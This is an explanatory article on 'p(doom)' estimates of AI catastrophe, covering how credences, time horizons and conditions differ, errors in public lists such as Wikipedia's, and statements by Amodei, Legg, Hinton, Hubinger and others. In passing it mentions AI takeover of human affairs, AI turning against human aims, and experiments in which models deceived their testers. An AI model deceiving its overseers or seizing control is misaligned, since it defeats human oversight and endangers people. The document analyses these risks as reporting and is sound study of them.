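# Probabilities of AI catastrophe stated by frontier lab leaders and by prominent academics: how to compare them and how far to trust them

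## What a stated probability of AI catastrophe is

Since 2023, many of the people who build the most capable AI systems, and many of the academics whose research led to those systems, have said publicly how likely they think AI is to end in catastrophe. Their answers vary widely. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, gave a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI*. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, has called the risk "non-zero". The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton puts it at 10–20%, while Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with him, puts it near zero. Such a figure is informally called *p(doom)*, after the mathematical notation for the probability of an event, though speakers often don't define "doom".

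The four answers may concern different events over different periods, although they look comparable side by side. Hassabis gave no figure. His "non-zero" is a *near-quantitative statement*, one that limits a probability without fixing it. Someone who puts the probability at 0.1% could say it as truthfully as someone who puts it at 60%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* quotes LeCun's remark that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". This is also a near-quantitative statement, since it gives an upper limit only to someone who knows what probability LeCun assigns to nuclear war.

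Amodei and Hassabis come from *frontier labs*, the companies that train the most capable AI models. The three that matter here are Anthropic, OpenAI (whose chief executive is Sam Altman) and Google DeepMind, which Hassabis now chairs, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief warns AI hacks are just the beginning* (2026). The best-known academics, who won the Turing Award together, are Hinton of the University of Toronto, LeCun of New York University and Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal. The two groups overlap. Hinton joined Google in 2013 and left in 2023, according to *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* (2025). LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta and then founded a company, AMI Labs. David Duvenaud, a Toronto professor with a very high p(doom), used to lead a safety team at Anthropic.

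### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of p(doom) is in a comment that the programmer Tim Tyler posted in May 2009 on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and the risks of advanced AI. Tyler meant the probability that the world would end from any cause, and was wondering why people had so consistently overestimated it. Tyler suggested attention-seeking as one reason, noting that the astronomer Martin Rees had attracted attention by writing of a probability of 0.5 in the book *Our Final Century*.

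For more than a decade, the term P(doom) was used mostly by AI researchers and readers of sites like LessWrong. It spread in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and Hinton and Bengio began to warn of AI's dangers. In July, the philosopher Nir Eisikovits (2023) wrote in *The 'existential danger' from AI isn't like an atomic bomb* that executives and safety researchers had been offering P(doom) predictions for months, though he thought the anxiety overblown. The worry had peaked in May, when the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's AI work.

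That sentence named an event but gave no probability. A person could sign it believing the probability was 1% or 50%, and a government deciding how much to spend on the problem, or how far to restrict an industry, would want to know which. Interviewers had already begun asking for numbers. In a March 2023 CBS interview, transcribed in the LessWrong post *Geoffrey Hinton—Full "not inconceivable" quote*, the interviewer asked Hinton what the chances were of AI wiping out humanity and whether one could put a number on them. Hinton laughed, said somewhere between zero and 100 percent, and would say only that it was "not inconceivable".

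On December 6, 2023, Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, opened a forum on long-term AI risk by asking every participant for a p(doom), according to people in the room who spoke to Axios for *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023). The answers varied widely, and some people declined to give one. One participant found it "kind of surreal". Schumer's prepared text, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), cited public concern and an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, and promised a discussion "in concrete and sober terms". Schumer confirmed to reporters that the subject had come up but would not give them a figure of his own.

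Schumer was conducting an *elicitation*, a procedure for obtaining probabilities from people, including the wording of the question and the format of the answer. His procedure was weak because he asked people aloud, in front of their colleagues and rivals, and used slang to name the event. Most public p(doom) figures come from similar settings, either interviews or conference stages.

### Credence and frequency

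A *credence* is how strongly a person believes something, expressed as a number between 0 and 1 or as a percentage. Suppose a couple planning a wedding wonder whether an old friend who has just moved abroad will come, and one of them says "70%". The speaker reached that number by weighing the friend's loyalty against the price of the flight and a new employer's holiday rules, since no table of past cases gives the answer.

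An accident rate, unlike a credence, is calculated from records. If 8,000 of the 200,000 drivers in an insurer's records crashed last year, the rate is 4%, and a competitor who gets a different figure from the same records has made a mistake. But two careful people can study the same evidence and hold different credences without either making an arithmetic error.

P(doom) is a credence, a person's degree of belief that AI will cause a catastrophe. As the explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* points out, someone who gives 20% does not mean that doom has followed in 20% of some *reference class*, a set of comparable past cases. We have no record of any earlier species building machines more capable than itself. The figure is also not the probability that catastrophe is already inevitable, though the word "doom" can suggest this. Someone who gives 20% may think that the outcome depends entirely on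 what people do next.

One traditional way to explain a probability like 25% is through betting. A credence of 25% corresponds to *odds* of 1 to 3, the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not, and someone who holds it should think it fair to stake £1 against £3 on the event. Bets on human extinction don't work well because nobody would be left to collect. A comparison with a random draw works better. A person whose credence is 25% thinks the event exactly as likely as drawing a red ball at random from a bag of 100 balls, 25 of them red. If the event seems more likely than that, the person can increase the number of red balls until the two seem equally likely.

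The comparison shows what the number means but supplies no evidence for it. Hinton told CNN that people who estimate such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling", and Axios set the remark beside his own estimate of 10–20%. The two are consistent because a gut feeling can be a real credence, and people act on such credences whenever they choose a job or a spouse. The remark does count against treating the difference between 10% and 12% as if it had been measured.

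### The event, the period and the condition

A credence is always about a particular claim. According to Axios, some people who give a p(doom) mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. Three terms distinguish these meanings.

*Extinction* is the death of all humans, so an engineered virus that killed nine in ten people would not cause it.

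*Existential catastrophe* covers extinction and also any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. If AI systems came to run the world for good, and people lived comfortably but could never again change its course, that would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

*AI takeover* means that AI systems gain control over human affairs against human wishes, whether or not people die. Hinton's 10–20% sometimes refers to this event, as when TechSpot quotes him giving it as the chance that "these things will take over". A takeover that people reversed after a year would not be an existential catastrophe. Terrorists who used an obedient AI model to design a virus that killed everyone would have caused extinction without a takeover.

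Every extinction is an existential catastrophe, so a consistent person cannot give extinction a higher probability than existential catastrophe. Takeover only partly overlaps with both, and its probability may be higher or lower than either. One person's estimates for different outcomes can differ widely. In April 2023 Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, gave about 50% to humanity having irreversibly damaged its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and only about 20% to an AI takeover. Quoting the 50% as his estimate of takeover risk would more than double it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has given a range from 5% to 50%, depending on the definition of doom.

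The *horizon* is the period that a probability covers. When Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, gave a figure above 10% in September 2026, it was for the next decade. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers about the next hundred years. Isaac King noted in *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means the chance that AI kills everyone at any time in the indefinite future. If the risk were 10% in each decade, the chance of humanity surviving a century would be 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the risk over the century would be about 65%. But few people expect the danger to be spread so evenly, and a speaker who thinks it will all come in the next twenty years would give the same figure for fifty years as for a hundred. A listener therefore cannot convert a probability from one horizon to another without knowing when the speaker expects the danger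 to come.

A *conditional probability* is the probability of an event if something else happens. In this subject the "something else" is usually the arrival of *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than humans at nearly every mental task. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, has given 50% for doom if someone creates superintelligence, which is no forecast that anyone will. To get from a conditional figure to an unconditional one, write C for catastrophe and S for superintelligence:

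P(C) = P(C if S) × P(S) + P(C if not S) × P(not S)

A person might think that superintelligence is 60% likely this century, that catastrophe is 30% likely if it comes, and that catastrophe is 1% likely if it does not. The overall probability of catastrophe is then 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.01 × 0.40, or about 18%. If asked for a p(doom), this person could honestly give either the 30% that assumes superintelligence or the overall 18%.

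A stated probability also depends on what people choose to do, which speakers rarely mention. Someone might give 5% if governments agree on strict controls and 40% if they do nothing. If that person gives an interviewer a single figure, it includes a guess about politics. The figure may then fall because a treaty looks more likely, even if the person's view of the technology hasn't changed.

### Independent impressions and all-things-considered estimates

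Other people's opinions are also evidence. A doctor who studies an X-ray may think a fracture is 60% likely, learn that two equally experienced colleagues put it at 20%, and settle on 35%. The 60% is the doctor's *independent impression*, based only on the doctor's own reasoning. The 35% is an *all-things-considered estimate*, which also gives weight to other people's views.

Hinton has stated both an independent impression and an all-things-considered estimate. In a June 2024 question-and-answer session with METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, he said that his own view put the existential threat at more than 50%, but that he does not usually say so because other people think it is lower. His more familiar figure of 10–20% takes account of what the people he knows believe. An all-things-considered estimate is the better guide to what the person who holds it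 will do. Independent impressions are better for finding out how many people have reached a conclusion separately, because people who have all moved their estimates towards each other's will seem to agree more than their own reasoning would lead them to.

### Calibration and sincerity

Once listeners know what a figure refers to, they still have to decide how far to trust it. That decision involves two separate questions, which arguments about p(doom) often confuse.

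*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and outcomes. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 20% of the days given a 20% chance of rain. Calibration is a property of many forecasts taken together, so one wet day after a forecast of 20% proves very little. *Sincerity* is the match between the probability a person states and the one they hold. It concerns the speaker's honesty and doesn't depend on the outcome.

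Suppose four builders each tell their customers, over many jobs, that there is a 20% chance of finishing late. Two believe it, but the other two think the chance is 60% and say 20% to win the work.

| | About 20% of jobs finish late | About 60% of jobs finish late |
|---|---|---|
| **Believes 20%, states 20%** | Sincere, well calibrated | Sincere, badly calibrated |
| **Believes 60%, states 20%** | Insincere, but the stated figure happens to be accurate | Insincere, badly calibrated |

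All four builders tell the customer the same thing. The builder at the top right is honest but mistaken. The builder at the bottom left is lying, but the private belief behind the lie is too pessimistic and the lie happens to be accurate, so customers who rely on it will plan correctly. The builder at the bottom right knows the true rate and hides it.

Each fault would be exposed by different evidence. Records of late jobs would show which builders state accurate figures, but not which of them lie. To detect a lie, a customer would need to overhear the builders talking among themselves, or notice that one never books two jobs back to back. A motive to mislead is weaker evidence than either, and it can also make a sincere builder's figure less accurate, since a builder who badly needs the contract may come to believe the 20%.

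Tyler's 2009 comment makes two claims that are easy to confuse. The first, that people have consistently overestimated the chance of doom, is about calibration. The second, that they do it to get attention, is about motive, and it leaves open whether they believe what they say. Suspicions that one lab leader talks up the danger to make the product sound powerful, or that another talks it down to keep regulators away, are also about motive. Either leader might still be stating a real belief, and either figure might be right whether or not the leader believes it.

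## Establishing what was said and what it refers to

Readers need to know what a speaker was asked and how they answered before judging whether a stated probability is calibrated or sincere. Most readers find these figures in news stories or online lists that give little more than a name and a percentage. They can recover the rest by going back to the original recording or transcript and noting nine details: the question, the exact words of the answer, the event, the time horizon, any condition, the form of the answer, the date, the occasion, and whether the person spoke for an employer. It is best to mark any detail the speaker left open as "not stated", because the next reader would mistake a guess for part of the statement.

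### How a missing detail misleads

In June 2025, Wikipedia's article *P(doom)* listed Sam Altman's p(doom) as more than 50%, citing a 2016 CNN story about a household robot. CNN had quoted Altman as saying at a tech forum the previous autumn that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", but had cut some words from the middle of his sentence. A Wikipedia editor then turned "most likely" into ">50%", a number that does not appear in the quotation.

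The meaning of a short answer depends on the question. Suppose an interviewer asks whether there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, and the guest replies "sure, something like that". The interviewer chose both the number and the event, but someone who read only a headline giving the guest's p(doom) as 10% would not know that.

It can be unclear what event a stated probability refers to. Wikipedia's *P(doom)* article listed the Canadian computer scientist Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, at 0% in June 2025 without comment. By August, an editor had added a note that Sutton does not consider human extinction necessarily bad. If that explains the 0%, the figure reflects what Sutton counts as a catastrophe, and he might still think extinction quite likely.

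News articles often leave out the time period when they list several people's estimates together. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported Evan Hubinger's estimate that the chance of human extinction within the next decade is over 10%, and said influential people had held the same position for years. It cited Hinton's 10–20% for extinction, with no time period, Elon Musk's figure of up to 20%, and Amodei's 25% for things going "really, really badly". Hubinger's estimate looks like the lowest of the four, but it may be the most alarming because it is for the worst outcome and covers only the years to 2036.

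Leaving out a condition can double an estimate. AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, last modified in December 2023, lists two figures that the philosopher Toby Ord gave in 2020. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120 at 10%, and the chance that humanity fails to survive and keep control of its future at 20% if something more intelligent than humans arrives this century. Conditions about what people do can matter even more. In 2019 the safety researcher Adam Gleave put the chance of AI causing a significant risk of harm at 60–70% without any safety efforts, 30–40% with middling efforts and 10–20% with the best ones.

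An answer may be a single value, a range, a bound such as "over 10%", a comparison or a refusal. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover under 10% or over 90% in a scenario where someone develops very powerful AI soon. Wikipedia's table now lists his p(doom) as "10–90%". His own estimate presumably lay within that range, but he was criticizing other people's overconfidence and had offered no range of his own. A simple protection against this kind of error is to keep the original wording, as Michael Aird did in his database of existential-risk estimates. He converted every estimate into a percentage but kept the speaker's original expression in brackets after it, so a reader can undo the conversion.

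People also change their estimates. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, gave a probability of more than 80% in 2023, up from about 20% two years earlier, so an undated quotation could use either figure. Estimates may also change over shorter periods for no particular reason. According to AI Impacts, many of the people on its list said their probability varied from day to day or was a very rough guess.

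The occasion helps show how seriously the speaker meant the number. In January 2026 Roko Mijic, a writer known for the AI thought experiment Roko's basilisk, posted "My P(doom) is negative 50%". A probability cannot be negative, so this was presumably a joke, or a way of saying that AI will reduce the danger humanity already faces. In early 2026 *P(doom)* still listed Mijic's value as −60% to −50%, in the same column as everyone else's.

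Finally, a person with a prominent job may not be speaking for their employer. Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", which sounds like a claim about his colleagues as well, but he gave the figure of over 10% as his own view. Writing that "Anthropic puts extinction at over 10%" therefore attributes one employee's estimate to the whole company. According to Axios, many readers still took the post for a message from Anthropic and called it either a communications blunder or fear marketing before the company sold shares to the public.

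### A full record: Shane Legg's "5–50%"

In December 2026, Wikipedia's table gave Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, a p(doom) of "c. 5–50%" and dated it 23 May 2025. The cited source is a question-and-answer post on LessWrong from 2011, about fourteen years earlier. An editor had looked at the post on 23 May 2025, and that retrieval date ended up in the column for the date of the statement.

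Alexander Kruel, the interviewer, emailed researchers to ask what they thought about the risks of advanced AI. In his standard email, reproduced in *Interview series on risks from AI*, he said that he was not a journalist and was conducting "an informal interview for a community blog". The post introduced Legg as a researcher with a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence and did not mention DeepMind. Wikipedia's table lists him as the chief AGI scientist of Google DeepMind (AGI, or *artificial general intelligence*, is AI that can do practically any mental task a person can). He took that title only in 2023, when, as TIME reported, DeepMind merged with Google Brain.

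Kruel first asked Legg by what year he saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI being developed, assuming no wars or disasters and favourable political and economic development. Legg answered 2018, 2028 and 2050. These percentages are the chances that the technology will have arrived by each year, and the assumption about wars and disasters applies only to this question.

The second question asked for the probability of "negative/extremely negative consequences as a result of badly done AI". Kruel added a remark that set it out as two conditional probabilities:

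P(negative consequences if badly done AI) = ?

P(extremely negative consequences if badly done AI) = ?

The remark defined "negative" as human extinction and "extremely negative" as human suffering. Without the remark, most people would assume that "extremely negative" meant extinction. Kruel later confirmed in the comments that Legg had received the remarks along with the questions.

Legg replied that a lot depended on definitions. He expected humans to go extinct eventually, with technology likely playing a part, but saw a big difference between extinction within a year of something like human-level AI and extinction within a million years. Of extinction within a year, he wrote, "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." He did not think anybody had a good estimate. He thought prolonged suffering was quite unlikely, because a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would probably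 do it efficiently.

The 5–50% therefore refers to extinction within about a year of human-level AI. It probably also assumes that the AI is badly done, since Kruel asked about that case, but Legg did not repeat this condition and may have been thinking of human-level AI in general. The difference could be large. If Legg saw a 40% chance of developers doing the job badly, and almost no danger otherwise, 5–50% for badly done AI would become 2–20% for human-level AI of any kind.

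Legg named two values far apart to illustrate that he didn't know the probability. His "5–50%" therefore doesn't mean, as a range normally would, that he thought values outside it were unlikely.

Readers could also draw misleading numbers from two of his other answers. Asked how likely an AI was to modify itself to massively superhuman intelligence within hours, days or five years, he gave no probability and wrote that it could be very fast or impossible. Asked which existential risk would matter most if nobody did anything about it, he named AI as his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen close behind. A person could rank AI first and still think every existential risk is small.

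| Detail | Legg's statement |
|---|---|
| **Source** | Written answers in a LessWrong post |
| **Question** | Probability of human extinction as a result of badly done AI |
| **Exact words** | "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." |
| **Event** | Human extinction |
| **Horizon** | Within a year of something like human-level AI |
| **Condition** | Human-level AI arrives; probably also that it is badly done |
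| **Form** | Two illustrative values after "I don't know" |
| **Date** | 2011 |
| **Occasion** | Informal email interview for a community blog |
| **Speaking for an employer** | Not stated; introduced as a researcher |

Legg wrote in 2011 that he did not know how likely extinction was within a year of human-level AI, "maybe 5%, maybe 50%". Even other answers in Kruel's series may not be comparable with this one, because Kruel revised the questions twice after asking LessWrong readers for advice. In a later version, he asked about extinction within 100 years caused by an AI that can modify itself and that nobody has proved safe.

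### Public lists as instruments

Most people who quote a p(doom) take it from a list, and the main weakness of these lists is that their entries are hard to compare. Wikipedia's editors acknowledge that the predictions concern different outcomes. PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values*, from a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, warns that people use different definitions and often give no time horizon, which makes comparison "a bit difficult". It still ranks the values together, alongside the risks of a gunshot wound to the chest, a year of weekly BASE jumping and a shark attack. The shark figure covers one year, while a p(doom) may cover a century. The ranking also mixes average survey answers with remarks by individuals.

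Readers can follow individual entries in Wikipedia's article *P(doom)* from early 2025 onward by comparing copies of it on other websites.

| | Early 2025 | June 2025 | August 2025 | Early 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bengio** | 20% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| **Musk** | 10–20% | 10–30% | 10–30% | 10–30% | 10–20% |
| **Hinton** | 10% to >50% | >50% | 10–20% and >50% | 10–20% and >50% | 10–20% and >50% |
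| **Altman** | not listed | >50% | not listed | >0% | >0% |
| **Karnofsky** | not listed | 50% | 50% | 50% | 10–90% |

The figure listed for Bengio fell sharply between the tables of early 2026 and December 2026, but this doesn't show that he became less worried, because editors cited the same July 2023 news article throughout. Bengio gave about 20% in that article, and an editor seems to have mistaken one of the 50% estimates that went into his calculation for the result. The range listed for Musk also widened and then narrowed again while its cited article stayed the same.

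In early 2025, Hinton's entry gave a single range, "10% to >50%", which the editors had combined from two sources, with a note that the estimate covered 30 years and assumed AI would not be "strongly regulated". By June, the editors had removed both the lower figure and the note. The August version improved the entry by separating Hinton's all-things-considered estimate from his independent impression, but it did not restore the condition or the time horizon. PauseAI's entry for Hinton places a recent remark, "Kinda 50-50" on good outcomes for humanity, beside an earlier figure of 10%, and dates neither.

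By December 2026 Wikipedia's editors had added a column of dates to the table, and these need as much checking as the figures. The date for Legg is when the source was retrieved. The entries for Hendrycks, the software engineer Grady Booch and the Anthropic researcher Jan Leike all come from Fast Company's *P(doom) is AI's latest apocalypse metric*, published on 7 December 2023. The table gives that date for Hendrycks and Booch but 12 July 2023 for Leike, evidently because someone swapped the day and the month.

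Turning a comparison into a number can also distort it. Booch likened the chance of doom to that of all the oxygen in his room moving into one corner and suffocating him. The table gives this as "c. 0%", which loses little. LeCun's remark that AI is less likely to wipe us out than an asteroid became "<0.01%", but that number depends on someone's estimate of the asteroid risk.

Some lists are better. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* groups people by whether they think external controls on AI can work, and marks those who build or fund the systems. AI Impacts has separate columns for what each person estimated, the year, the source, and whether the figure is the person's latest best guess. But it lists a 10% from 2019 as Paul Christiano's latest figure, although he published a detailed set of estimates in April 2023. That 10% also measures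 how much worse the future is on average because of failures to align AI (make its aims compatible with ours), not the probability of a catastrophe. A 10% chance of losing everything would give the same average as the certainty of losing a tenth.

These lists work best as an index to the original statements, because none of them is a sample of expert opinion. Wikipedia's has included journalists and a live streamer, and its entries for Sutton and the forecaster Eli Lifland were removed between August 2025 and early 2026. Their removal would have changed the column's average even though nobody had changed their mind. Aird adds that many people who gave estimates had probably seen one another's. Weak figures can also persist. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* found that people in the field still often rely on claims from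 poorly applied methods when sounder estimates exist.

### Whether the term is too ambiguous to use

Going back to the source does not help if the speaker never settled on a meaning. In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King argues that people should drop the term because it is ambiguous. It can mean the chance that AI kills us within five to ten years, within 80 to 200 years, soon after someone builds AGI, or soon after superintelligence, and King thinks there are about ten more possibilities. These probabilities may differ greatly, and people disagree about them for different reasons. If one person doubts that language models can lead to AGI, and another expects AGI soon but doubts that superintelligence would be hard to align, exchanging only numbers will not show them what they disagree about.

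A commenter on King's post showed how the term can also create a disagreement. Alice and Bob both think that humans will very probably lose power to AI and survive. Alice counts this as doom and says 90%. Bob counts only extinction, says 5%, and adds that building AI is worth the risk. Alice now believes that Bob considers a loss of power unlikely, when in fact he thinks it 95% likely and accepts it. The term can just as easily hide a disagreement. In *Taboo P(doom)*, another LessWrong post, two people have the same p(doom), but one expects machines to kill humans for their atoms and the other expects a slow loss of control in which nobody dies.

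The obvious reply is that whoever asks the question can define it. An interviewer might ask for the chance that everyone dies within a generation of superintelligence arriving. Someone responding to *Stop talking about p(doom)* on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested splitting the figure into the probability of AGI and the probability of doom if it arrives. A commenter on *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* complains that the term confuses takeover with extinction, but constantly thinks about the risk under stated conditions, such as a leading company having a three-year lead over its rivals. King partly agrees with this reply. He recommends saying exactly which future events one means when the listener understands probability. With anyone else, he would use ordinary language, such as "It's risky", instead of explicit probabilities.

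Liron Shapira, who asks guests for their p(doom) on the podcast *Doom Debates*, defends asking the question even when it is loosely defined. He says that more than a third of his guests don't accept that the risk is between 10% and 90%, and that their views on policy often follow from this. A vague question is probably good enough to distinguish someone at 0.1% from someone at 50%. It is too imprecise for comparing Amodei's 25% with Hinton's 10–20%, because different definitions could easily account for the whole gap.

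Well-specified questions would remove most of the ambiguity from future interviews, but they can't clarify the figures already in circulation. Precise wording is not always enough either. Kruel gave Legg the event and the condition in writing, but Legg still had to supply a horizon himself and left it unclear whether he had accepted the condition. An interviewer who wants a usable figure should read the answer back, with its event, horizon and condition, so the person can correct it.

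## Statements by leaders and researchers at Anthropic

Dario Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic in 2021 after leaving OpenAI, has given the best-known probability estimate from the company. He has kept to nearly the same number since 2023, but journalists have reported it as the probability of different events.

### Amodei's figure from 2023 to 2026

In a 2023 podcast, Amodei said there was a 10–25% chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale ...". Newcomer's *AI Kills Us All* (2023) quoted the words that October to introduce an episode about doomsday scenarios. The quoted words describe the size of the disaster but don't specify its cause, death toll or time frame. Human extinction would qualify, but so would a war fought with AI weapons that ruined most of the world's cities and left billions alive. That war would still count if the survivors rebuilt over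 two centuries, although it would not be an existential catastrophe because the damage wasn't permanent.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (June 2025) defined p(doom) as the probability that superintelligent AI destroys humanity, and then reported that Amodei was on record with a p(doom) of 10–25%. His figure was originally for civilization-scale disasters, which is a broader category.

On 17 September 2025, Axios chief executive Jim VandeHei asked Amodei on stage at the company's summit in Washington to estimate the risk from AI. Axios published two versions of the question. In its article, VandeHei asked for Amodei's "(p)doom number", which Axios explained as the probability that AI destroys humanity. In its post on X, reproduced by Windows Central, he asked for the probability that AI "ends in disaster". Amodei said "I really hate that term" and gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really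 badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well".

The two figures add up to 100%, so Amodei was dividing all possible futures into two groups. The most natural reading is that the 25% covers autonomous AI, threats to national security and the loss of jobs together. If "really, really badly" meant only extinction, a world where a dictator used AI to rule forever would count as going really, really well, which he can hardly have meant. The dangers he listed in an essay four months later also support the broader reading. They were AI acting against people on its own, terrorists using it to destroy, governments or companies using it to seize power, mass unemployment, and the upheaval of very rapid change. His answer leaves open how bad unemployment would have to be before it counted.

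Many readers saw a more extreme version of Amodei's answer in the press. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* described the 25% as the chance of a "society-ending disaster", and Windows Central wrote of AI "dooming us all". His 25% presumably includes extinction, but his answer doesn't show how much of the 25% that accounts for.

Amodei's statements also don't show that he became more worried between 2023 and 2025. The 25% he gave in 2025 was already the top of his 2023 range of 10–25%, and Axios noted that he had given that number before. Someone with a range in mind who has to name one figure on stage may pick one end of it. A chart that used the midpoint of the 2023 range, 17.5%, would misleadingly show his estimate rising by more than 40% in two years.

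### The Bloomberg interview

The figure came up again in 2026, but this time the interviewer, Emily Chang, stated it. She interviewed Amodei at Anthropic's headquarters on 30 April for Bloomberg's series *The Circuit*, according to a photo caption in Egypt Independent. Bloomberg released the documentary on 10 June (*Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut*, 2026) and a longer cut of the interview a week later.

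According to a transcript by Cockatoo, a transcription service, Chang said Amodei had put the chance of "civilizational collapse" at roughly 10–25%, and asked him whether something Anthropic built might cause it. Amodei said he certainly hoped not. He said the probability comes from the technology itself and from there being many countries and companies, with new companies forming if anyone leaves a gap. He compared Anthropic to an airline that is ten times safer than its rivals but still cannot guarantee that its planes will never crash. Chang said nobody would board a plane with a 25% chance of crashing.

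The AI Corner's newsletter *Dario Amodei's full picture* quotes Amodei's reply: "25% is too high. We're trying to make that probability much, much lower." The second sentence shows that he meant the risk was too high to accept. Read alone, the first could be taken to mean that he now thought the true figure was below 25%. The newsletter also wrongly attributes Chang's remark about the plane to Amodei.

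In this exchange Amodei accepted the number without repeating it, and "collapse" was Chang's word. A summary of the longer cut, in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), says that he "reaffirmed" a 10–25% chance of civilizational collapse and that he thinks Anthropic lowers the probability more than it raises it. Bloomberg's own chapter list, reproduced in Video Highlight's *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, calls the passage "Civilization collapse". Anyone quoting the documentary should say that Amodei did not dispute the figure when Chang put it to him. His 2023 wording is still the better guide to what the range refers to, because he chose it himself.

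Amodei attributed the probability to competition between countries and companies, an explanation missing from the earlier statements. This implies that his estimate includes a guess about whether the competitors will agree to slow down.

### Likelihood in Amodei's essays

Amodei's long essay of January 2026, *The Adolescence of Technology*, is a more considered statement than an interview answer. He warns that nothing in the essay is "intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood". He does discuss likelihood in several places, but in words rather than numbers.

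| Subject | Amodei's wording |
|---|---|
| **AI more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, within 1–2 years** | "a decent chance" |
| **The same, within the next few years** | "a very strong chance" |
| **People overcoming the risks, if they act decisively and carefully** | "our odds are good" |
| **AI turning against human aims** | "a real risk with a measurable probability of happening" |
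| **A major biological attack, possibly killing millions** | "a serious risk" |

None of these phrases, including "measurable probability", gives a percentage for catastrophe. In the essay, Amodei does say he expects AI to disrupt 50% of entry-level white-collar jobs over one to five years, a figure quoted by Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, but this is a share of jobs, not a probability. In the Bloomberg interview, he described the jobs figure as "an order of magnitude for how crazy things could be". He may hold his 10–25% estimate just as loosely.

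Amodei rejects the idea that existential risk from AI is "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles". He is objecting to people who argue from general principles that any sufficiently capable AI will seek power, because he thinks AI behaviour is too hard to predict that way. This does not imply a probability below 50%, since someone could accept the objection and still think a catastrophe likely on other grounds, such as experiments in which models deceived their testers.

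"Our odds are good" may also seem to conflict with a 25% chance of disaster, but it comes with a condition. Suppose that Amodei thinks a disaster is 10% likely if people act decisively and 40% likely if they don't, and that he sees an even chance of each. His overall probability would then be:

0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.25

He could truthfully call the odds good in the first case and still give an interviewer 25% overall, so the essay gives no reason to think he had lowered his estimate since the summit.

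The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, complains that Amodei claims only that AI *could* get out of control, when the question is whether it will. He also complains that Amodei writes of "autonomy" where he should write "AI takeover" or "everyone dies". The word "could", like Hassabis' "non-zero", rules out almost nothing, so it is of little use to anyone looking for a probability. Mowshowitz puts the chance of such powerful AI by the end of 2027 at under 10%. It is hard to know how far he disagrees with Amodei's "decent chance", because Amodei might have meant 10% or 40%.

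Amodei wrote more about timing in a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He said that AI models had already shown they could threaten cybersecurity, that biological risks might soon follow, and that serious risks from AI acting on its own "may not be far behind". He added that the most powerful systems might come to threaten humanity, "perhaps relatively soon". These remarks suggest that he expects much of the danger within years rather than centuries, which partly makes up for the missing time horizon, but they don't give a date.

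In August 2026, Amodei denied that his message had been too negative. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports a long post on X in which he argued that his essays give equal space to risks and benefits, and that social media clips make him sound gloomier than he is. He promised to keep addressing the risks honestly, and three weeks later other people at Anthropic were doing so.

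### The posts of September 2026

In early September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training a language model. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and wrote, without giving a probability, that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

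News outlets disagree about the day but agree on the order of the posts. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* dates the thread to Sunday 6 September. Nolan (2026) gives Monday in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, and Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* dates the resignation to Tuesday.

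Evan Hubinger replied on Tuesday 8 September that Coxon was correct, and put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10% "within the next decade". Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence, and was not clearly on track to get one.

Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, then wrote that AI could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", possibly in the next few years. Nolan notes that Marks was posting in a personal capacity. Marks gave no probability either, so only Hubinger's statement, of the three, included one.

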